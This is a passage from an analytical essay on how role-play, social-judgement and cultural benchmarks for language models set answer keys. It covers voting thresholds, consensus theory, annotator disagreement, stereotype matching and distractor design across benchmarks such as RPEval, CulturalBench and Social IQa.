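The chance that an evenly split item passes goes up and down as the number of votes increases, because votes come in whole numbers. An item with four votes is more likely to pass than one with three. When an evenly split item passes, its key is the answer that happened to get more votes.

An item can also get the wrong key when a majority of people favor one answer. If 60% of people would say "yes" and five people chosen at random vote, the item passes with "yes" as the key 33.7% of the time and with "no" 8.7% of the time. About one in five of the items that pass would then have the minority's answer as the key.

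The 55% rule for emotions is weaker still. Even if people are evenly split between two emotions, an item with three or five votes always passes, because one emotion must get at least two votes out of three or three out of five. This could matter for an item in which a friend announces her engagement to Amy, who smiles when other people get engaged but envies them. The expected answer is jealousy, together with the words "Wow, congratulations! I'm so happy for you." Some voters could easily have picked the emotion Amy shows instead of the one she feels.

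These calculations don't show how many of RPEval's answer keys are due to chance. That depends on how many scenarios people disagreed on and how many votes each one received, and El Boudouri and colleagues publish only the average number of votes. Anyone with the individual votes could quickly find the doubtful items.

### RPEval's results

El Boudouri and colleagues tested three models from 2024, all since superseded.

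| Model | Emotion | Yes/no | Staying in character | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 53.11% | 73.86% | 59.75% | 62.24% |
| GPT-4o | 56.00% | 71.41% | 5.81% | 44.41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.25% | 29.59% | 48.13% | 39.33% |

The averages weight the three categories equally, although one has only 241 items, less than 3% of the benchmark. That category accounts for nearly all of the 18-point gap between GPT-4o's and Gemini-1.5-Pro's averages. If every item counted equally, GPT-4o would average about 65% and Gemini-1.5-Pro about 67%.

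The strangest result is Llama-3.2-1B's score of 29.59% on yes/no items, where random guessing would give 50%. El Boudouri and colleagues attribute it to the limitations of small models, but a lack of ability should produce a score near 50%. Something else must be lowering the score, and there are at least two possible causes.

The model may have favoured one answer. If it always said "no" and 70.4% of the keys were "yes", it would score 29.6%. Or many of its replies may have been malformed, meaning that the program could not read them as "yes" or "no". A malformed reply earns nothing, so the score is:

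> Accuracy = (1 − share of malformed replies) × accuracy on the remaining replies

A model that guessed at random would score 29.6% if about 41% of its replies were malformed. A model that was right in 70% of its readable replies would get the same score if about 58% of all its replies were malformed. The score could therefore come from a model that ignores the scenario, one that guesses, or one that usually judges the character correctly but often fails to answer in the required form.

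To tell these apart, a reader would need the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the share of malformed replies, but the paper gives neither. El Boudouri and colleagues have released the dataset, so anyone should be able to count the "yes" answers, but counting malformed replies requires the models' output or a new run.

The share of yes/no items whose correct answer is "yes" also affects how to interpret the better models' scores. If it were 70.4%, a program that always answered "yes" would score only one point below GPT-4o and less than four below Gemini-1.5-Pro. If it were 50%, both models would score well above any fixed answer. The correct answer is "yes" for both published yes/no items, but two items are far too few to support either possibility.

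El Boudouri and colleagues also report no human score. An item could pass even if some voters disagreed with its key, so a person answering afresh would not score 100%, and a model's 74% might be close to what people achieve. They ran each model six times and found a standard deviation of about 0.89 points in the average scores. The results are therefore repeatable, but repeating the test can't reveal a wrong key, because every run uses the same key.

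### Rules built into the scenario

RPEval scores its 241 items on staying in character by a rule instead of a vote. Someone asks a character about something the character can't know, and any reply passes unless it contains the forbidden fact. In one item, a friend asks a British sergeant in the First World War when Steve Jobs died, and any reply without the date is correct.

A rule like this is easy to apply and hard to dispute. GPT-4o broke it by naming Christopher Nolan as the director of the film *Inception* while playing a Russian monk in 1125. But passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model that has never heard of *Inception* passes by being unable to name its director, and a reply that has nothing to do with monks also passes. This may partly explain why Llama-3.2-1B, by far the smallest of the three models, beat GPT-4o by 42 points in this category.

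In other benchmarks, the rule picks out one option. RoleConflictBench, for instance, treats the more urgent of two conflicting duties as the correct choice. The cook item could work the same way if the question were "What does the custom of this ship require?" C would then be correct regardless of what anyone thought of the custom. A high score would mean that the model can find and apply a stated rule, which is a narrower skill than judging what to say to a frightened sailor.

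Programs that generate keys from rules can also make mistakes. ToMi tests theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want, feel or intend. A program writes short stories in which people move objects, and produces questions and keys about where the objects are and what the characters believe. For *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (2025), Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues generated 100 stories with 600 questions and checked them by hand. The key contradicted the story in 50 questions, or about 8%. After they corrected these and other faults in the data and scoring, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85%. Errors of this kind are easier to correct than a bad vote, because fixing the rule corrects every affected key at once.

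A rule for deciding answers can be applied perfectly and still not suit the test's purpose. Another RPEval item illustrates this, though its answer was decided by vote. Detective Hayes plants evidence and puts his career before the truth. When a colleague asks whether he really wants to risk convicting an innocent man, the keyed answer is "yes", which fits Hayes but is wrong by ordinary moral standards. *RoleCDE*, a benchmark with nearly 240,000 dilemmas of this sort, found that several mainstream models tend to make the moral choice instead of the one that fits the role. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the builders decided to measure moral judgment or fidelity to the role.

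### Options that stand for traits

When the options represent personality traits, as in the police scenarios by Yost and colleagues, a high score for conscientiousness means only that the model often picked responses labelled conscientious. No option is treated as correct, but the trait labels can be wrong. For *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, four psychologists rated how dependable each of 89 responses was, and their agreement was .66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If experts differ this much about whether a response is dependable, a model's choice of that response is uncertain evidence that the model is dependable.

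### How often published keys are doubtful

New readers may disagree with answer keys that a benchmark's builders accepted. Palta, Balepur and colleagues tested this in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), which Mousavi and colleagues discuss as earlier work. Palta, Balepur and colleagues took 250 items from Social IQa, which has short questions about people's feelings, motives and actions, and CommonsenseQA, which covers general everyday knowledge. Neither benchmark involves role-play, but both have a single keyed answer per item. The researchers collected 5,000 plausibility ratings of individual answer options.

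In 56 of the 250 items (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the one marked correct. When the researchers read these items, they often found an ambiguous question or options that did not fit it. Some feelings are also too similar to tell apart. If a question offers both "proud" and "relieved" for someone who has just passed a difficult exam, the scene may give no reason to prefer one. People were also more likely to disagree about which option was best when the top two had similar ratings.

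Language models had low accuracy on these 56 items, and their scores varied a lot. A model or person that always chose the option people found most plausible would score zero on them and 77.6% on the whole sample, so low accuracy on these items does not by itself show poor common sense. But each item had only 20 plausibility ratings, spread over all its options, so chance could have decided some of the narrow leads.

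Mousavi and colleagues audited the Social IQa development set, the part with public answers. Two researchers reviewed each of the 1,954 items and judged 576 (29.5%) to be flawed. Of these, 361 had problems of meaning, such as attributing an action to the wrong person or being so vague that several answers were equally plausible. Another 130 had unrealistic or socially odd answers, and 85 had faults such as duplicate options or broken grammar.

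Removing the flawed items raised GPT-4's score from 81% to 90% and that of o1, a later OpenAI model, from 80% to 92%. These figures imply that GPT-4 answered about 60% of the removed items correctly and o1 about half, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers used the models' answers to help find suspicious items, so items that a model got wrong may have been more likely to be removed. This may explain part of the rise.

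The cleaned scores aren't quite comparable with the human score, because o1's 92% is for the cleaned set and the human 87% is for the full set, including the flawed items. Mousavi and colleagues note that o1 exceeds human accuracy, but people would probably do better on the cleaned set too.

Some of the answers marked correct don't answer the question. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) examined questions from Social-IQ 2.0, a benchmark about videos of people that is unrelated to the similarly named Social IQa, and found keys such as "this is a test" and "I do not speak Spanish". Almost 6% of the questions had keys like these, serious typing errors or pairs of nearly identical options. One careful reader could have caught most of these faults.

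### What filtering by agreement removes

Test designers usually guard against bad answer keys by having several people answer each item and dropping the items on which they disagree. In tests for people, this can remove a large share of the material. Soemantri, Findyartini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia*, asked 102 experts and 20 students to rate possible responses to situations in medical training. They kept a response if at least 70% of the raters put it on the same side of the scale, appropriate or inappropriate. This removed 176 responses (30%) and left 412. *Surgical Professionalism*, also from Indonesia, describes a test in which ten experts reviewed 49 scenarios. Of these, 23 scenarios were removed, some for lack of consensus and others because their content overlapped.

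Both tests used a 70% threshold, like RPEval, but the chance that a disputed response passes depends heavily on the number of raters. If all 122 people in the first study rated a response on which opinion was evenly split, its chance of passing would be less than one in 100,000. In the second study, the experts settled the answer key through two rounds of discussion. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead people to agree because they defer to a confident colleague.

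With enough raters, filtering removes most of the items that have no clear answer. But raters disagree for different reasons, and the percentage who agree doesn't show which one applies. They may have misread a clumsy sentence. They may also understand the situation perfectly well and differ about what to do, for example when honesty would hurt a friend or when loyalty to a colleague conflicts with duty to a customer. Social judgement matters most in situations like these, and a strict filter removes them as well as the badly worded items.

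SocialBench lost group items in this way, mostly ones about neutral characters. Some were probably unclear, but others may have been good scenes in which a neutral person could reasonably have acted in more than one way. The remaining items have more obvious answers, so a model can score 90% on them and still do badly on the difficult cases that were removed.

Filtering also makes the majority's view look more settled than it was. On an item that passes with 75% agreement, a quarter of the voters chose the other answer, but the benchmark counts that answer as wrong. If the same people are often in the minority, the test partly measures whether a model shares the outlook of the larger group. This problem is greater when the subject is culture and the voters come mostly from one country.

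When people disagree about the correct answer to an item, test builders can sometimes save it from being discarded by stating the standard for judging replies in the question. For example, people who split between A, B and C when asked for the best reply might mostly agree on A when asked which reply the cook would give.

Rewording the item wouldn't settle other disagreements. For example, readers could disagree about whether thirty years at sea might have made the cook gentler with frightened boys than his profile suggests. A test builder can keep such an item by using the older MSCEIT scoring, in which each answer's score is the share of experts who chose it. But if the experts are evenly split between two replies, both score 0.5, and the item can't distinguish a model that understands the cook from one that picks between those two replies at random.

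## Whose answer counts when the subject is culture

When an item is about a culture, the answer key depends on who is asked. If a benchmark builder asks whether a sailor who spoiled the soup should report to the mate, the crew would say yes, because that is the ship's custom. People who have never been to sea might prefer that the cook comfort him, and asking more of them would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The builder has to decide who belongs to the culture and how many of its members must agree.

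### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A researcher who asks villagers about the causes of illness knows neither the culturally correct answers nor which villagers are well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement. Their method, cultural consensus theory, works because people who know an answer will agree with each other, while people who guess will agree only by chance. Tennis players, for example, should agree more about the rules of tennis than non-players do.

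The theory gives each informant a competence, D, which is the probability that the person knows the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know it guesses among the L options. The probability of a correct answer is therefore:

> P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

With a competence of 0.7 and five options, this is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76.

Two informants always match if both know the answer. Otherwise at least one is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L:

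> P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

We can therefore calculate the product of two people's competences from how often their answers match. Three people are enough to work out each one's competence without an answer key. Suppose Ama, Ben and Carl answer many questions with four options. Ama and Ben match on 79% of them, Ama and Carl on 58.75%, and Ben and Carl on 55%. The three products are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Ama's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, which is 0.9. Ben's is 0.8 and Carl's is 0.5.

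The estimated key gives more weight to the more competent informants. With four options, Ama is 37 times as likely to choose the correct option as any particular wrong one. For Carl, the figure is 5. If Carl and another person of his competence agree on a different answer from Ama's, their combined figure is 5 × 5 = 25, so Ama's answer is still more probable, even though a majority vote would reject it. Because of this weighting, the method needs few people, and Romney and colleagues report good results from as few as four informants on familiar subjects.

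The calculation assumes that informants answer independently, that each informant is equally competent on every question, and that a single set of correct answers applies to everyone in the sample. Romney and colleagues call the third assumption "Common Truth". If Carl belongs to a community with different customs, the model will treat his answers as ignorance and give them little weight. Researchers can sometimes detect this mistake from the data. For example, Romney and colleagues conclude that the model does not apply if some people's answers are negatively correlated with other people's.

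### When members of a culture disagree

Recent work on Arabic shows how assuming a single set of answers can fail. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), annotators from five Arab regions rated the cultural appropriateness of model responses from 1 to 5. Their ratings were within one point of each other in 74.1% of the comparisons. But each of the 50 most disputed cases received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost all of them both annotators gave a coherent reason. They mostly disagreed about whether an appropriate response should take an explicit Arab-Islamic stance or give an even-handed account. Averaging the two ratings to 3 would represent neither view, and taking a vote would count one of them as wrong.

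Some later versions of consensus theory allow several sets of correct answers, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on one of them. A benchmark could use such a model to find groups of annotators with different customs and give each group its own answer key, although this would take far more than five annotators per item.

Asking language models to vote on the answers would not solve the problem. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to World Values Survey answers from ten countries and to answers from ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, that were told which country to represent. The models' answers showed a stronger consensus than people's on ten of 12 subjects in the five more ethnically diverse countries, and on eight in the five less diverse ones. On economic values, the models'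 consensus was stronger than people's but matched it on only about 30% of the questions. Some of the extra agreement may come from the method, because the 60 sets of model answers came from only ten models, each prompted in six ways, so they were not independent. Even so, using these models as voters would probably make a country look more united than it is.

### CulturalBench

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had people and AI write the questions for *CulturalBench* together. Its 1,696 questions cover 45 countries and regions and 17 topics, such as food, greetings and work. The benchmark doesn't involve role-play, but builders of role-play tests could use the same method to write and check items.

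A participant began with something from their own life, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned this into a question with four options, which the participant could edit. The participant then tried the question on another AI and revised it to make it harder, with suggestions from the platform. People therefore supplied the cultural knowledge, while a model supplied much of the wording. Because the process favored questions that were difficult for the AI of the time, the scores are a poor measure of how often a model would get ordinary questions wrong.

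Five other people from the region then answered each question. They needed the right nationality and must have lived mainly in the region before the age of 18. They could select several options, say that none was correct or say that they didn't know. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. They discarded more than 40% of the over 3,000 questions that entered this stage.

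A vote among five people can miss a real difference, as can a vote among RPEval's small groups. If a fifth of a country's people follow a different custom, a random group of five will include at most one of them 74% of the time, and the majority's custom will then usually become the only correct answer. Chiu and colleagues say they could not easily recruit more people because the platform had fewer than 30 active annotators from some countries, such as Bangladesh.

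Letting annotators choose several options helps when a culture has more than one common custom. For example, annotators could choose both chopsticks and spoons when asked which utensils Chinese people usually use. There were 142 questions with more than one correct answer and 1,554 with just one.

The benchmark has two forms:

- In the Easy form, the model chooses one of four options, so chance level is 25%. For questions with several correct answers, the options are combinations, such as "(i) and (iv)".
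- In the Hard form, the model judges each of the four answers separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Random guessing succeeds 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time.

The best model, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored 89.6% on the Easy form and about 61% on the Hard form. Human accuracy was 92.4%. Chiu and colleagues interpret the gap between the forms as a sign that multiple choice lets models guess the most likely option. That may explain part of the gap, but the Hard form is also stricter because a model must judge all four statements correctly. A model that judged each statement correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right on 61% of the questions, so o1's knowledge could be almost as good as its Easy score suggests.

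Questions with several correct answers were especially hard for the models. On the Hard form, the models averaged 20.9% on these questions and 49.6% on the others, whereas people's scores differed by only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to settle on a single answer. A model that always marked only one option as true would score zero on every question with two correct answers, even if it knew both customs.

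Models averaged 57.9% on questions about North America and 37.8% on those about the Middle East and West Asia. They may know the Middle East less well, but the gap could also partly reflect differences in the difficulty of the topics, which participants chose themselves. Participants from Italy wrote most often about food, while those from Israel favoured religion.

### The Ghana and United States test

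Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, involved both Ghanaians and Americans at every stage after choosing the questions. They based their approach on cultural consensus theory. Their test has 175 multiple-choice questions, each in three versions, for a total of 525 items. One version has clues to Ghana, one has clues to the United States, and one has no cultural clues. A question about saving coins, for example, mentions pesewas in the Ghanaian version and pennies in the American one.

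Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, first chose 200 questions from three existing benchmarks because she expected Ghanaians to disagree with the keys. The researchers then recruited 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers, who contributed in three rounds of surveys:

1. Volunteers wrote a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer for their own country. Their comments also led to 25 more questions.
2. Other answers and these were mixed together, and volunteers rated each one from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers took a high-rated and a low-rated answer from each country.
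3. Between four and seven people from each country saw the resulting four options and chose the best. The researchers kept a question if at least 75% chose the same answer and it was also the one with the high rating.

In the coin question, for example, the correct answer is a susu box (a savings box) in the Ghanaian version and a piggy bank in the American one. The distractors are an asanka, which is a bowl, and a wishing well. Every version has the same four options, so a model that answers "piggy bank" to both gets the American question right and the Ghanaian one wrong.

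This method is effective for testing whether a model adjusts its answer to the culture. In the American version, Llama3-70B, the best model tested, chose the American answer 77% of the time and the Ghanaian answer 18% of the time. In the Ghanaian version, it chose the Ghanaian answer 60% of the time. With no cultural clues, it chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian answer 23% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

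A chance level of 25% makes the score of 60% look better than it should, because the distractors are easy to eliminate. When Acquaye and colleagues showed Llama3-70B only the four options, without the question, it chose one of the two correct answers 83% of the time. The difficulty is therefore mostly in choosing between those two, where guessing would be right half the time. Without the question, the model chose the Ghanaian and American answers equally often, about 42% each, so its preference for American answers on the full test doesn't come from their wording.

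When the only options were the Ghanaian key and the Ghanaian distractor, Llama3-70B was right about nine times out of ten. It could usually identify a sensible Ghanaian answer, but it often chose the American one when both were available.

In one item, Kojo, a father of two, wants to make Bronya (Christmas in Ghana) feel more magical for his family. The answer marked correct is to have enough food, drinks and fun games, and the American answer is to decorate the tree and the house. Five of seven models chose the decorations. Gemma-7B was one of the two that chose correctly, but its explanation did little more than repeat the question, so its choice is poor evidence of knowledge about how Ghanaians celebrate. The marked answer is also open to dispute. Acquaye and colleagues note that Ghana does have Christmas trees, mostly in institutions, and it would not be a mistake for a Ghanaian family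 to have one at home.

The test also makes the two countries look more different than they are. The researchers started with questions where they expected disagreement. If the highest-rated Ghanaian and American answers were too similar, the researchers moved down the list until they found a contrast. The scores therefore apply to situations where customs differ, not to everyday life in general. The volunteers were mostly young, and Acquaye and colleagues warn that the most popular answers may represent the larger ethnic groups.

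### CulturalPersonas

*Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) combines culture with role-play in CulturalPersonas, a benchmark covering Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. For each country, GPT-4o extracted ten cultural norms from 30 academic articles, then wrote ten scenarios for each norm. It also wrote five questions for each scenario, one for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). This gives 500 questions per country and 3,000 in total.

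Here, a model writes the material and members of the culture check it. For each country, two students born and raised there reviewed all ten norms, but only ten scenarios and 50 questions, a tenth of the country's total. Agreement that the norms were representative was at least 90% in every country. This shows that the students recognised the norms, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen the same ones to describe their country.

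In one Brazilian item, the norm is *jeitinho*, a talent for finding quick, creative ways around a problem. Lucas is stuck in traffic on the way to an important meeting, so he takes side streets that only locals know and comes across a street festival. The model has to imagine being Lucas and decide whether to stop. The five answers range from definitely taking time to explore the festival (high openness) to having no interest in getting sidetracked (low openness).

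None of these answers is wrong, so Dey and colleagues compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of personality scores among people from the same country, using an existing collection of questionnaires. They tell the model to imagine it was born and raised in that country and give it two of the norms. The model's score is the distance between the two distributions, roughly how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other, so a lower score is better.

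Dey and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, all from 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the distance between the models' results and people's was 12% to 34% smaller with CulturalPersonas than with five other personality tests, depending on the country and the test. Removing the country and the norms from the prompt increased the distance by 31.2% for Brazil. The researchers conclude that culturally specific scenarios help models express personality more like people do.

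The comparison has some weaknesses. The human scores used as the standard come from a different questionnaire, so nobody knows how Brazilians would respond to Lucas's dilemma. The sample sizes are also very uneven, with 212,625 people from the United States and 98 from Saudi Arabia. GPT-4o was told to avoid answer options with obviously high or low levels of a trait, and these milder options could change the spread of a model's answers and bring it closer to the human spread for reasons unrelated to culture.

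It is also unclear what a good match would mean for role-play. Dey and colleagues produced the distribution by repeatedly sampling from a model's probabilities for the five options. This simulates a population, but Lucas is one person. If he always stops at festivals, a model that plays him well should nearly always choose the first answer, which would move its answers away from the Brazilian average.

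Finally, the item tests little knowledge of Brazil. *Jeitinho* explains why Lucas took the side streets, but the model isn't asked about that. It only has to decide whether he is more interested in a festival or in being early, which it could do just as well if he lived in another country.

### How an item can reward stereotypes

An item can also have the opposite problem, where only the country matters. A model given "Japan" can choose the option with the best-known Japanese custom and ignore the rest of the scene. Dey and colleagues provide an example, although it comes from their written-answer test. GPT-4o-mini, playing someone from Japan, had to respond after a mistake at work upset a colleague. The researchers judged the reply that began "I would bow deeply" to be the most culturally appropriate of three. Many people in Japan might bow in that situation, but whether a deep bow is right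 surely depends on how serious the mistake was and who the colleague is. The scenario specifies neither, so the bow is the only sign of cultural skill.

Chiu and colleagues tested how well this kind of matching works on CulturalBench. They used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have similar lists. For each question, they chose the option whose list was most similar to that of the country's name. This method doesn't use the question itself, yet it found the correct answer 40.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It works because "chopsticks", for instance, is more closely related to "China" than "spoon" is.

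Large models can use much richer associations. *The Culture Within* (2026), which covers 75 countries, finds that without any cultural information, models' answers fit Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points better than other countries. Naming the country cuts this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points, but the improvement doesn't show whether the models understood the situation or just recalled what the country is known for.

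Treating a country's best-known custom as the correct answer may not be a problem when a question asks what most people there do, because that custom is often correct. It is a problem in role-play, where the character is an individual. A profile might describe a Ghanaian father who grew up in Chicago and puts up a tree every December. If the keyed answer about his Christmas is still the usual Ghanaian food, drinks and games, the item rewards a model for ignoring the profile.

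Stating the norm in the item creates a different problem. In *The Culture Within*, models given a false norm chose the correct one of two options only 29.1% to 44.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They mostly followed the stated norm, even though it was wrong for the country. An item that states its norm therefore tests whether a model can apply a rule, as with the custom on the cook's ship, and naming the country adds little.

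Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026), in *Macaron*, tried to prevent stereotype matching when writing the questions. They told annotators from 20 countries to avoid both tourist facts and trivia that most locals wouldn't know. The distractors had to come from the same culture as the correct answer, so that a model could not find it by eliminating foreign options. Three more native speakers answered every question, and all three agreed on 90.9% of them on average. The writing rules make the country's name far less useful as a clue, but each question still has one correct answer for the whole country.

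### Following a norm and avoiding it

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) goes further and varies whether the character follows the norm. It uses health questions from users with Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali or Vietnamese backgrounds. The model answers in its own words, so the test is neither multiple choice nor role-play by the model, but the same variation would work in both formats.

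Each invented user, or persona, randomly accepts or rejects each cultural value on a list. A value scores +1 if the persona accepts it and −1 if not, and the persona's attitude to a norm is the average score of the values behind it. For example, the Afghan norm that a person may hesitate to ask questions is linked to respect for authority and to politeness. A persona who accepts both values averages +1 and follows the norm, one who rejects both averages −1 and avoids it, and one who accepts only one averages 0 and is neutral.

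Each culture has ten personas, each with 18 earlier conversations that reveal these attitudes. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but left indirect clues, such as a greeting of *Namaste* or a mention of halal food. Each persona then asks 52 health questions, for a total of 3,120. GPT-5.2 scores the replies with a checklist of ways to accommodate the persona's attitudes. The checklist leaves out neutral norms.

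Given the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 adapted to 6.5% of the norms that personas followed and 51.7% of those they avoided. Varadarajan and colleagues call the second figure "stereotype resistance", but they suggest that it mostly reflects a Western default. Their baseline supports this, since the same model scored 3.5% and 47.3% without any information about the persona. Nearly all of its apparent success at avoiding norms came from giving the advice it would have given anyone. When the researchers told it each persona's attitudes directly, its score rose to 22.2% on followed norms but stayed at about 51% on avoided ones.

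The exact percentages are uncertain, because GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and checklists, and its scores agreed with those of two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. But such errors are unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

To prevent a model from getting a high overall score by doing only one thing well, Varadarajan and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two rates:

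> Score = 2 × follow × avoid / (follow + avoid)

For GPT-5.2, this gives about 11.5%, although the ordinary average is 29.1%. Builders of multiple-choice tests could do the same by writing each item twice, once for a character who follows the custom and once for one who doesn't. Three imaginary models show the effect:

| Model | Character follows the custom | Character avoids it | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
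|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best-known custom | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always ignores the custom | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Reads the profile, with some errors | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If every character in a test followed the custom, the first model would get a perfect score and beat the model that reads the profile.

### Six criticisms of cultural benchmarks

Many of these problems are common to cultural benchmarks generally. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined a hand-picked set of well-known benchmarks and criticised six design choices. They took the viewpoint of anthropology, which treats culture as something people continually perform, change and argue about. They refer to 20 benchmarks but list 21, and the counts below are from that list.

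| Criticised choice | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|
| Using material or people from online platforms, which favour Western, urban users | 20 |
| Treating a few annotators as representatives of a culture | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales or yes/no answers | 7 |
| Treating a country as a culture | 6 |
| Assuming agreement where people disagree | 6 |
| Removing the context from a situation | 4 |

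The counts depend on judgement and are sometimes hard to reconcile with the text. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a test of social bias, for lacking historical context, but don't mark it for this in the list. They also don't mark CulturalBench for treating countries as cultures, although Chiu and colleagues assign both questions and annotators mainly by country. The list is more useful for knowing which faults to look for than for measuring how common each one is.

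AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend working with social scientists and the communities concerned from the beginning. They also want benchmarks to record disagreement and allow several correct answers, instead of treating the minority's view as noise.

### The case for simplification

Benchmark builders are mostly aware of these objections and have practical reasons for their choices. Dey and colleagues argue that people in a country share a history, customs and institutions, and that much of the available data is labelled by country. They add that average personality scores differ between countries. That is a good reason to expect a person's country to be somewhat informative about them, but it doesn't show that people within a country are alike.

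Language involves a similar compromise. CulturalBench and CulturalPersonas are entirely in English, which lets researchers compare countries without also measuring how well a model reads Bengali or Zulu. But a model that can apologise in English to an imaginary Zulu speaker may still be unable to do it in Zulu.

The more thorough methods also take more work. Acquaye and colleagues needed 241 volunteers and three rounds of surveys to produce 175 questions about two countries. They recruited the Ghanaians through social media and emails to institutions because the main crowdsourcing platforms were not accessible in Ghana. Dey and colleagues had GPT-4o write 3,000 questions about six countries and had 12 people check a sample. If every builder had to use the first method, many countries would probably have no tests.

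Even AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can be a useful category, as long as it is one among several. CulturalBench gives a small example of how this can work. Questions about Welsh customs failed the vote because annotators from elsewhere in the United Kingdom mostly said they didn't know the answer. Chiu and colleagues noticed the pattern and gave such questions to people living in Wales. They could do this only because annotators were allowed to say "I don't know". Forced guesses would have looked like disagreement, and the researchers would have had no reason to ask anyone else.

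## How the wrong answers are written

Even when everyone agrees on the correct answer, a question tests little if the other options are easy to reject. A distractor, or wrong option, has to be tempting enough that a model without the intended skill might pick it, but still wrong, so that a model with the skill will not. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) prompts a language model to write medical distractors that are strictly incorrect and highly misleading. The wrong drug can sound as convincing as the right one, but a reply in a social situation is usually tempting because a sensible person might give it, which is also a reason to count it as correct.

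Suppose the question about the ship's cook is "Which reply would the cook give?" The correct answer is A, "Yes. He'll shout, and then he'll eat biscuit. Scrub the pot." Distractor D, in which the cook claims that the captain never minds about food, is wrong but not very tempting, because the profile describes the cook as blunt. The question writer might replace it with "He'll roar for a bit. Get that pot clean." That reply is tempting because it is as short and honest as A, but this also makes it a correct answer.

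The author could also change a fact: "He'll laugh, and then he'll eat biscuit. Scrub the pot." This answer is in the cook's voice and is clearly wrong, because the captain has a temper. But a model that knows about the captain can reject it without understanding the cook.

One way to make wrong answers tempting but still wrong is to check for each quality in a separate step. For its Chinese part, *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), which tests whether a model can choose how a short scene continues, first set aside candidate wrong answers that scored too high, since these might also be correct. Human annotators then picked the most confusing of the rest.

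### Writing wrong answers by hand

The most obvious way to get wrong answers is to ask people to write them. For the Story Cloze task, one person wrote both a right and a wrong ending for each four-sentence story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer. The builders also tried nine simple programs on the task, and all scored near the chance level of 50%.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, nevertheless found that the endings alone often gave away the right answer. They trained a simple classifier on the endings' length and their short sequences of words and letters. Without access to the stories, it chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, only 2.3 points below the best result published at the time.

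Right and wrong endings were similar in length, averaging 8.75 and 8.47 words. But right endings had more pronouns and more often used "and", while wrong endings more often began with a name and used more negative words, such as "hates". Some of these differences resemble those that other researchers have found between truthful and deceptive writing.

Having one author write every option removes differences in vocabulary between writers, but other cues remain because continuing a story sensibly is a different task from thinking of something that doesn't follow. A role-play item would have the same problem. The author imagines the cook when writing the correct answer and someone else when writing the wrong ones, and may well exaggerate that other person's kindness or formality.

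Stricter instructions seem to help. COPA's writers, who were producing a test about causes and effects, had to be brief and avoid proper names and slang. The classifier that had worked on Story Cloze scored only 53.2% on COPA, where guessing would score 50%. But COPA has just 1,000 examples, so the classifier had less to learn from.

### Social IQa and answers to a different question

*SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large benchmark for common sense about social situations. Each of its 37,588 items has a short context, a question and three options. The benchmark's builders knew about the Story Cloze leak.

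Sap and colleagues started with ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. It distinguishes nine kinds of inference, such as what a person needed beforehand, what the person will want next and how others will react. They turned these into nine kinds of question, which they later reduced to six by combining questions about the main person with those about other people. The most common were about what someone will want to do next (29%) and how someone will feel (21%).

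Paid online workers expanded each event into a context. In one, Alex spills the food she has just prepared all over the floor. The question is what Alex will want to do next, and the correct answer is "mop up". The workers also wrote two wrong answers, which had to resemble the right ones in topic, length and style. The wrong answers in the published item, "taste the food" and "run around in the mess", were presumably written this way.

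Other workers produced a second set of wrong answers by correctly answering a different question about the same context, such as what Alex needed to do before this. Their answers included having slippery hands and getting ready to eat, which fit the story but are not what Alex will want to do next. Sap and colleagues call this question-switching. Because these workers were trying to be right, their answers should lack the signs that an answer was written to be wrong.

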